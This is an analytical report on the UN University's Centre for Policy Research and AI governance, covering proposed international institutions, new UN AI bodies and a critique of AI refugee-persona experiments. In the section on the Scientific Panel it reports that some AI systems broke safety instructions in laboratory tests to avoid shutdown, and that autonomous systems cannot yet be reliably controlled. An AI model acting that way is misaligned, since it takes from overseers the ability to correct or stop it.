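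The last four obstacles limit what regulators can do. AI develops faster than they can write rules, and companies are trying to build autonomous agents that nobody yet knows how to control. Hausenloy and Dennis cited estimates that only 100 to 500 researchers worldwide work on AI safety. Finally, a few American companies dominate the field, and the US government may be reluctant to give up authority over them.

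Three of these premises, fast progress, easy copying and American dominance, broadly hold in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, scored GPT-4 at about 126 on its capabilities index in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 at 158 in April 2026, a rise about four times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months overall and by six to seven months in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* gives a longer estimate of eight to ten months, on tests whose data is private. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, according to the Paris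 Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). But Chinese companies now make the strongest downloadable models, so controlling American firms alone would do less to prevent copying than it would have in 2023.

### Four institutions as models for AI

Hausenloy and Dennis then compared four organisations that people had proposed as models. Three were those in the Centre's note, and the fourth was CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states share equipment that none could easily afford alone. Hausenloy and Dennis concluded that the UN could not simply copy any of the four.

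| Model | What it does | What Hausenloy and Dennis valued | Their main objections | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites and materials | A record of verification; regulators might track AI chips as they track uranium | No agreed standard to verify, too few experts, built for states and not companies | Premature |
| CERN | Runs shared research facilities | Pooled money and computing for safety research | Does not govern anyone; rival companies have little reason to join; one centre might slow safety research | Poor match |
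| ICAO | Sets aviation standards that states enforce | Treaty authority that respects national sovereignty | A treaty is unlikely; a new standard takes about two years; much of AI's risk arises before release | Premature and too slow |
| IPCC | Assesses climate science | Credibility with many states, at a cost of about $6 million a year | No enforcement, secretive companies, scarce experts | Best first step, on a smaller scale |

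Hausenloy and Dennis's preference for the IPCC brought them close to Miailhe's 2018 proposal. Some of their objections do little to separate the four models. Slowness counts against all of them, because no international body moves as fast as AI. The objection that the IAEA deals with states applies to climate treaties too, even though private companies produce most emissions. Hausenloy and Dennis made this point about climate themselves and thought the UN had still achieved some progress there. The lack of an agreed safety test is a stronger objection to an AI inspectorate, because an inspector can weigh uranium but nobody had a comparable way to measure how dangerous a model was.

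Researchers still use the same comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists Hausenloy and Dennis among several groups that propose combining functions from different institutions, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the IAEA and the IPCC.

### AI as a commons

Hausenloy and Dennis were puzzled that the heads of leading AI companies warned of catastrophe but kept building AI. They explained this as a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it. Here the resource is society's capacity to benefit from AI "without tipping into disaster". Societies can adapt to only so much change at a time, and every developer who speeds up uses some of that capacity.

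Suppose, as an invented example, that there are five developers. A developer gains 10 by speeding up, but the resulting accidents and disruption reduce every developer's payoff by 3, including its own. Whatever the others do, speeding up leaves a developer 10 − 3 = 7 better off. If all five speed up, each ends up with 10 − 15 = −5, whereas each would have had zero if all had held back. A penalty for speeding up would have to exceed 7 to change the developers' choices, so mild disapproval would not be enough.

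They looked for a solution in the work of Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. They used eight steps drawn from her work to advise the AI Advisory Body. The Body should first define the commons, with a focus on extreme risks and human control, and then fit the rules to local conditions while encouraging countries to agree on best practice. The third step is to involve those the rules affect. They wanted the United States and China to take part from the start, followed by consultations around the world that might produce a Universal Declaration on AI in 2024.

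The next steps are monitoring and sanctions. Governments would track the hardware used to train AI models, test the models, and fine or block companies that broke the rules. The UN would offer model laws and encourage countries to coordinate, but would not inspect or punish anyone itself. The last three steps are low-cost ways to settle disputes, legitimacy gained by involving companies and the public, and governance at several levels, which would let small groups of countries try out rules before others adopted them.

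The third step also included a call to halt the open release of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, until the world had agreed on how much risk to accept. This follows from the worry about copying, because no one can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) presents the opposite view, that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. A halt would also have to cover the Chinese companies that now lead in downloadable models.

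Ostrom's lessons are hard to apply to AI. Many of the communities she studied were fairly small, and their members could see who was taking too much. Hausenloy and Dennis defined the community as everyone alive and all future generations, most of whom cannot watch an AI company or take part in a decision. A rule against overuse would also be very hard to write. Fishers can estimate how many fish are left and set a quota, but nobody can say how much more technological change a society can absorb this year.

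### Binding oversight and buying time

Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors set out the parts of a possible permanent UN system, including a treaty and an assembly. Hausenloy and Dennis thought it premature to launch an international organisation for AI, apart from something like a small IPCC, and wanted the UN to build norms and consensus. The disagreement is partly about timing. Hausenloy and Dennis could also imagine all 193 member states eventually signing a framework with strict safety requirements and audits, but they doubted that states could negotiate one soon, and pointed to long and sometimes failed treaty talks on migration and the oceans. Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors would answer with a convention that starts with principles and leaves the details for later. But their proposed starting point, UNESCO's recommendation, is a statement of ethics and contains no test that a foundation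 model could pass or fail.

Their advice is also in tension with their account of the problem. They wrote that "only binding oversight can coordinate responsible progress", because self-regulation fails when the rewards are immediate and the harms remote. Yet they advised against making the UN a regulator because it lacked technical experts, had little authority over companies and moved slowly. From 1980 to 2015, only 2 per cent of the UN's agendas concerned science and technology. If the UN regulated models it could not judge, important countries and companies might dismiss it altogether.

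They replied that the UN would be "buying time for technical regulatory capacity to grow". National governments would make the binding rules, and the UN would help those rules converge until a global regime became possible. This resolves the contradiction, since oversight can be binding without coming from the UN, but countries would still have a reason to race each other. In the example above, suppose that one country has two of the five developers and forbids them to speed up. The other three still speed up and gain 10 − 9 = 1 each, while the two that held back lose 9 each, more than the 5 they would have lost by racing. A government that expects this has a reason not to regulate first, and model laws from the UN do not change that unless other governments adopt them too.

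Norms alone do not slow AI development either, because developers or governments must act on them. Hausenloy and Dennis thought that human-level AI might be only years away and that binding international governance would take years to prepare. If both are right, the preparation may finish too late. Later evidence gives this worry some support. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals still depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. A UN inspectorate founded in 2023 would have lacked these tools too, so Hausenloy and Dennis's advice against a UN regulator was sound, but they had no convincing way to slow development in the meantime.

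### Updating existing UN bodies

In *Letter to the UN Secretary-General's Tech Envoy*, Ryan Nabil (2023) of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, urged the UN to start AI projects within its existing bodies instead of pursuing a general AI agency. The International Telecommunication Union, for instance, could do more on technical standards. He expected a single agency to handle autonomous weapons, surveillance and the needs of poorer economies badly, because these are separate problems of arms control, human rights and development. He accepted that some problems might eventually need a new institution.

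Nabil also rejected the comparison with nuclear energy. Governments dominate nuclear programmes, which need reactors, rare materials and often secret knowledge. Private companies lead in AI, and its methods are much easier to obtain. Rival governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous but have no such agreement on the long-term risks of AI. He therefore recommended voluntary frameworks, which are close to the norm-building that Hausenloy and Dennis wanted.

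In the letter, Nabil named arms control as an area where the UN had an advantage. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, a later version for the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, he replaced arms control with AI ethics and advised the UN to concentrate on civilian uses. The first UN resolution on autonomous weapons came between the two versions. It was not binding and mainly stressed the need to understand and address the problem, but India, Russia and three other states voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained.

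Nabil's plan works best where the danger depends on how people use AI. For example, a health agency can judge a diagnostic tool better than a general AI office. The plan suits foundation models less well because the same model may help a doctor, a propagandist and a hacker. Hausenloy and Dennis compared regulating such models sector by sector to "whack-a-mole", and the Effective Multilateralism Board had already listed silos as a fault of AI governance. Sectoral coordination, one of the Centre's building blocks, is a partial remedy that the UN could set up among its existing agencies without waiting for a treaty.

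## New UN bodies on AI and the UN's own use of AI, 2024–2026

The AI Advisory Body, to which the Centre had partly addressed its 2023 note, finished its work in September 2024 and preferred light institutions to a new agency. Its report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a fund for poorer countries, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Its best argument for using the UN was that 118 countries had joined none of seven AI initiatives outside it, such as the G20's principles and the Bletchley Declaration, and only seven countries had joined them all.

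The Body left verification and enforcement to be considered later if the risks became "more acute". That made agreement easier, but states need years to build an inspectorate, so they would have to recognise the danger long before it arrived.

### From the Compact to the first Global Dialogue

UN member states included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted that month. Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*. South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025) describes "considerable confusion" about how the Compact fits with existing UN work. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on the details, and in August 2025 the General Assembly established both bodies in resolution 79/325.

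The Scientific Panel has 40 members from 37 countries, including two each from the United States and China. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members serve as individuals and may inform policy but not prescribe it. They published their first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

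The panel found that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. More than a billion people used conversational AI every week, but most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most advanced models. Developers had no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Dozens of rules and frameworks for AI were in use, but they were fragmented and concentrated among a few corporations, and few included a way to measure whether they worked.

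Panel members also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late to be useful. The panel faces this problem too. It cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year, so an annual report soon describes outdated systems. The panel plans to publish updates and shorter briefs during the year, which should help.

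The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Guterres told the meeting that an experiment on whole societies was under way "without a plan, and without consent", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) notes that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body, so it can do little about this directly. The next round is in New York in May 2027, according to Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, so the Dialogue will meet less often than the Advisory Body wanted.

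Two more of the Body's ideas are partly under way. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, mentions a network of training centres, with nominations from more than 20 countries, and a proposed $3 billion fund. The table compares the UN's arrangements in late 2026 with the 13 building blocks in the Centre's note.

| Building block | State | What the UN has |
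|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | Exists | The Scientific Panel |
| Assessments | Exists | A preliminary report, with new assessments due every year |
| Assembly | In part | The Global Dialogue, which all governments can join but which cannot bind them |
| Invited organisations | In part | Civil society groups and other outsiders take part in the Dialogue |
| Secretariat | In part | An office for digital technology in general |
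| Capacity development | In part | The network of centres; the fund is still a proposal |
| Sectoral coordination | In part | A working group of UN agencies that is older than the note |
| Global standards and protocols | In part | Technical standards from the International Telecommunication Union and others, with no UN treaty on AI behind them |
| Convention, governing council, technical commission, regional commissions, coordination with human rights bodies | Missing | No dedicated AI equivalent |

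The UN has created the bodies that gather evidence and hold discussions, but not those that would make or apply rules. The match with the Centre's list does not show that the Centre caused any of them to be created. Fournier-Tombs led research for the Advisory Body, but many people had proposed a panel like the IPCC by 2023, as she acknowledged in her note.

### What the Centre wants from the new bodies

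Fournier-Tombs offered the panel advice a month after the Assembly created it. Her article in The Global Observatory, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), compares ways the UN already assesses risk. Scientists assess the climate for the whole world. UN bodies assess hunger in vulnerable countries one by one, and a certain level of food insecurity can trigger aid. Governments assess their own epidemic and nuclear risks and report them to the UN. On other subjects, the UN only collects data, which governments analyse themselves.

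She expected the panel to begin with a global assessment, and its preliminary report is indeed arranged by subject, not by country. She wanted the panel to add national assessments later, using measures comparable from year to year. Otherwise, she argued, nobody could tell whether a country's AI policy had worked. Existing observatories at UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, could produce these assessments, or governments could report on themselves.

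Her case for national figures is persuasive because governments make most AI policy. The comparison with hunger is less persuasive. Aid workers can measure malnutrition and know that food relieves it, but nobody has agreed on what level of AI risk should trigger action or what that action would be. Self-reporting would also work badly where the government causes the harm, for example through surveillance. Fournier-Tombs wrote that countries with little AI adoption have little AI risk, but criminals can use AI against people who have never used it.

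She also called global technical consensus a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on AI harms. But UNESCO's members agreed on a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 without a panel. Scientific consensus probably matters more for rules with measurable limits, where governments have to agree on what to measure.

The Centre covered the Global Dialogue with an interview, *The Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, in which Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, talked with the two co-chairs about why the General Assembly should have a forum on AI that is open to every state.

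Schoemaker, who heads the Centre's programme on digital and frontier technologies, gave a much sharper warning in September 2026 about the Compact's review, due in 2027. The president of the General Assembly appoints the diplomats who run the review, and if they define it narrowly, it will only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. Schoemaker wanted it to also cover the many arrangements outside the UN, including the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other members founded in Shanghai in July 2026, and Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the AI supply chain.

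These groups choose their own members. A state with minerals, money or chips to offer can negotiate for membership, but other states must accept whatever terms they get. Schoemaker called the groups "queues" for these weaker states. A broad UN review would at least let every affected country comment on the groups, but it could not make the groups consider those comments. A longer agenda would also burden small delegations most, and these were the ones Schoemaker wanted to help, so Schoemaker insisted that the UN pay for expertise and travel at the same time as it opened the talks.

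The article also proposed that the UN agree on a common purpose for its new AI bodies, examine the quality and origin of the data that AI systems use, and have states review each other's digital policies. Schoemaker cited the UN's reviews of human rights records and the International Monetary Fund's reviews of national economies as evidence that peer review can change behaviour without binding powers. The Fund is a poor example, because its members have a treaty obligation to cooperate with its reviews and may need a loan from it. Reviews of states would affect AI companies only through governments willing to regulate them.

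Schoemaker's last proposal was to work on "interoperability rather than architecture", that is, to help existing arrangements fit together instead of creating an institution above them. The Centre's position in 2023 was more ambitious. Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors had also wanted regional and global rules to fit together, but they had sketched a treaty, an assembly and a council as well. By 2026 there were more rival groups to connect and little sign that states wanted such a treaty, so the smaller aim is more realistic. However, it leaves the most dangerous systems without common limits unless the groups agree on some themselves.

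### Disinformation and prediction

The Centre also studied how AI was affecting the UN's own work. In September 2023 it published *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Disinformation and Conflict*, a brief by Fournier-Tombs, Rebecca Brubaker and Eduardo Albrecht from a project with the peacebuilding organisation Interpeace. According to a summary in Fournier-Tombs and colleagues' note on a global architecture, the project found growing concern that people would use AI to create and manipulate online content. It also found that platforms invested relatively little in moderation, especially in countries already in crisis, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo and Myanmar.

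As with Pauwels's warnings about deepfakes, concern about a harm is weak evidence about the harm itself. The finding on moderation is more useful because the case for hiring more moderators who speak the local language does not depend on how much AI adds to the harm. These moderators can remove a call to violence whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The Centre's *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* followed in January 2024. United Nations University describes it as a discussion paper on how the UN can handle the difficulties of adopting predictive tools. UN agencies had already tried some of these tools, including the UN refugee agency's Project Jetson, which used data to anticipate forced displacement in Somalia.

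Even a good forecasting model can be hard to use because outbreaks of violence are rare. In an invented example, ten of 1,000 districts will see fighting next month. A model that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the peaceful districts will raise about 59 alarms, 50 of them false. This may be good enough to decide where to telephone a local mediator, but not where to send peacekeepers. The results are also hard to learn from, because if the mediator succeeds, the alarm looks false.

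### Amina and Abdalla

*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025), the Centre's most controversial AI study, put two AI "personas" online to answer questions as a member of a particular group might. Both were based on the war in Sudan. Amina represented a middle-aged refugee in the Metche camp in Chad. Abdalla represented a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. Albrecht placed Abdalla in eastern Sudan but also near El Geneina, which is in the far west, close to the Chadian border.

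Each persona was a video avatar running on a language model. Before answering, the model searched a separate collection of documents for relevant passages. Albrecht used an "anthropologist agent", an AI system meant to find and organise material on its own, to assemble this collection. For each persona, it gathered several dozen surveys and reports and a similar number of cultural sources, such as folklore, religious texts, local news and diaspora discussions.

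Albrecht hoped that aid workers could question Amina when a real survey was too slow or dangerous, as during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, and that negotiators could practise on Abdalla. He argued that ordinary surveys also have faults, because interpreters are often untrained and refugees may tell an aid worker whatever seems likely to bring help. He thought answers from a persona might be better than nothing where no survey is possible.

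Albrecht tested Amina with 20 questions from four refugee surveys that were not in its document collection. He marked an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer in the survey. Amina got 16 right, or 80 per cent. If the questions had been a random sample, that score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 58 to 92 per cent. Albrecht called for caution because the test was so small.

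The published answers give more reason for caution. Twelve of the questions were yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to ten of them was yes. Amina got eight of the twelve right, two fewer than it would have by always answering yes. It gave no clear answer about anaemia or measles vaccination, and it twice claimed schooling that most refugees had not had. Albrecht marked its answers to the other eight questions, which were open or multiple-choice, all correct, including one in which Amina chose three of the four dangers listed.

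Some questions also overlapped. Two asked whether most of the refugees were women and children, and Amina answered both by putting the share at nearly 90 per cent, almost exactly the survey's figure. Few camp residents would know that figure, and the model probably got it from its training data or another report. If so, the test measured its ability to retrieve facts more than its ability to stand in for a refugee.

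Scoring by the most common answer also ignores differences between households. In one survey, 54 per cent of households said their children had not been in school before they fled. Amina said yes and was marked wrong, but up to 46 per cent of real households would have been marked wrong too. An aid agency needs to know how many families are in each group, and a single persona cannot show this. Albrecht cited research by Boelaert and colleagues in which language models gave too narrow a range of opinions and matched particular social groups poorly.

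The evidence for Abdalla is even thinner. Albrecht judged it by reading one short practice negotiation, without comparing that to talks with a real commander. Abdalla first asked for route plans and security guarantees for aid convoys, and in its second reply it called military escorts essential. By its fifth, it was proposing that neutral observers join RSF inspections. Human Rights Watch has accused the RSF of crimes against humanity, and a negotiator who trained on such an agreeable opponent might be badly unprepared for a real one.

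Albrecht then had the two personas discuss what would improve life in the region, and reported "surprising points of agreement". But he had asked Abdalla what it thought of Amina's remarks, and both avatars relied on language models from the same company. Agreement between two such systems about schools and clean water doesn't show what refugees and fighters would accept from each other.

Albrecht presented the personas at a workshop in May 2025. According to *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025), some participants objected that refugees are "very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Others feared that the personas would play down suffering or reinforce prejudice. Some thought they could help aid workers notice their own biases before meeting real refugees.

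The press reported on the project that July. A 404 Media reporter talked with Amina for *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* and remarked that the project used "an inhuman technology", even though the UN regards the dehumanisation of refugees as a major problem. *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar* quotes Albrecht telling 404 Media that he and his students were "just playing around with the concept". Fournier-Tombs said the idea was to make independent academic research available to the UN, according to People of Color in Tech (2025).

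Albrecht never presented the avatars as ready for use, but his paper was more ambitious than "playing around" suggests. He called personas a "potential game changer", wrote that they could replace older methods in some dangerous situations, and suggested using Amina's answers to make a quick case to donors. He also proposed connecting personas to forecasting systems such as Project Jetson to predict where people about to flee would go, which would add the personas' untested guesses to forecasts that are already uncertain.

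His argument that a persona is better than nothing is weakest when aid workers cannot reach a camp, which is the situation where he most wanted to use it. The workers also cannot check whether the persona is right, and its documents will not cover recent changes there. If an agency knows it has no data, it may keep looking for some, perhaps by telephoning people in the camp, but fluent answers from Amina may lead it to stop.

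Albrecht's safeguards deal with part of this. He recommended that personas be able to show which documents they used and how they reached their answers, and that agencies start with small trials. He also wanted the communities that personas represent to have real power over them. Refugee-led organisations from Darfur, for instance, would review and approve Amina. This is his best recommendation, but the avatars were already open to the public when he made it. It would also put agencies in contact with refugees, whom they could ask directly.

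### The current programme

The Centre's staff and emphasis have since changed. Fournier-Tombs has left, and UNU-CPR's *Eduardo Albrecht* lists Albrecht as former personnel. UNU-CPR's *Digital and Frontier Technologies* describes Schoemaker's programme, which covers AI, data, digital infrastructure, quantum computing, space technology and biotechnology. The programme's researchers study who controls these technologies, how governments manage the security risks, and who is left out. They also want to keep a running record of new rules and institutions for the UN and its member states.

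Two briefs from 2026 show the range of topics. One, published in June, covers how unequally countries are preparing for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Schoemaker expects the switch to new encryption to affect every identity system, payment network and public registry in the world, on a timetable set by sellers and donors. The other, published in August, returns to disinformation, this time as a cause of distrust in public institutions.

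In January 2026 the Centre published *Unlocking AI's Potential to Serve Humanity*, on how robotics, AI that analyses maps and satellite images, and communications networks can improve human and planetary well-being. A blog post that month, *Small AI, Big Results*, argued for cheap tools that each do one job. This argument has some support from the Scientific Panel, which reported that AI built for a single task brings measurable benefits when the task is well defined, the data exist and an institution uses the tool deliberately. Poor countries often lack the data and the institutions, so they may have to spend heavily on preparation before they can benefit from a cheap tool.
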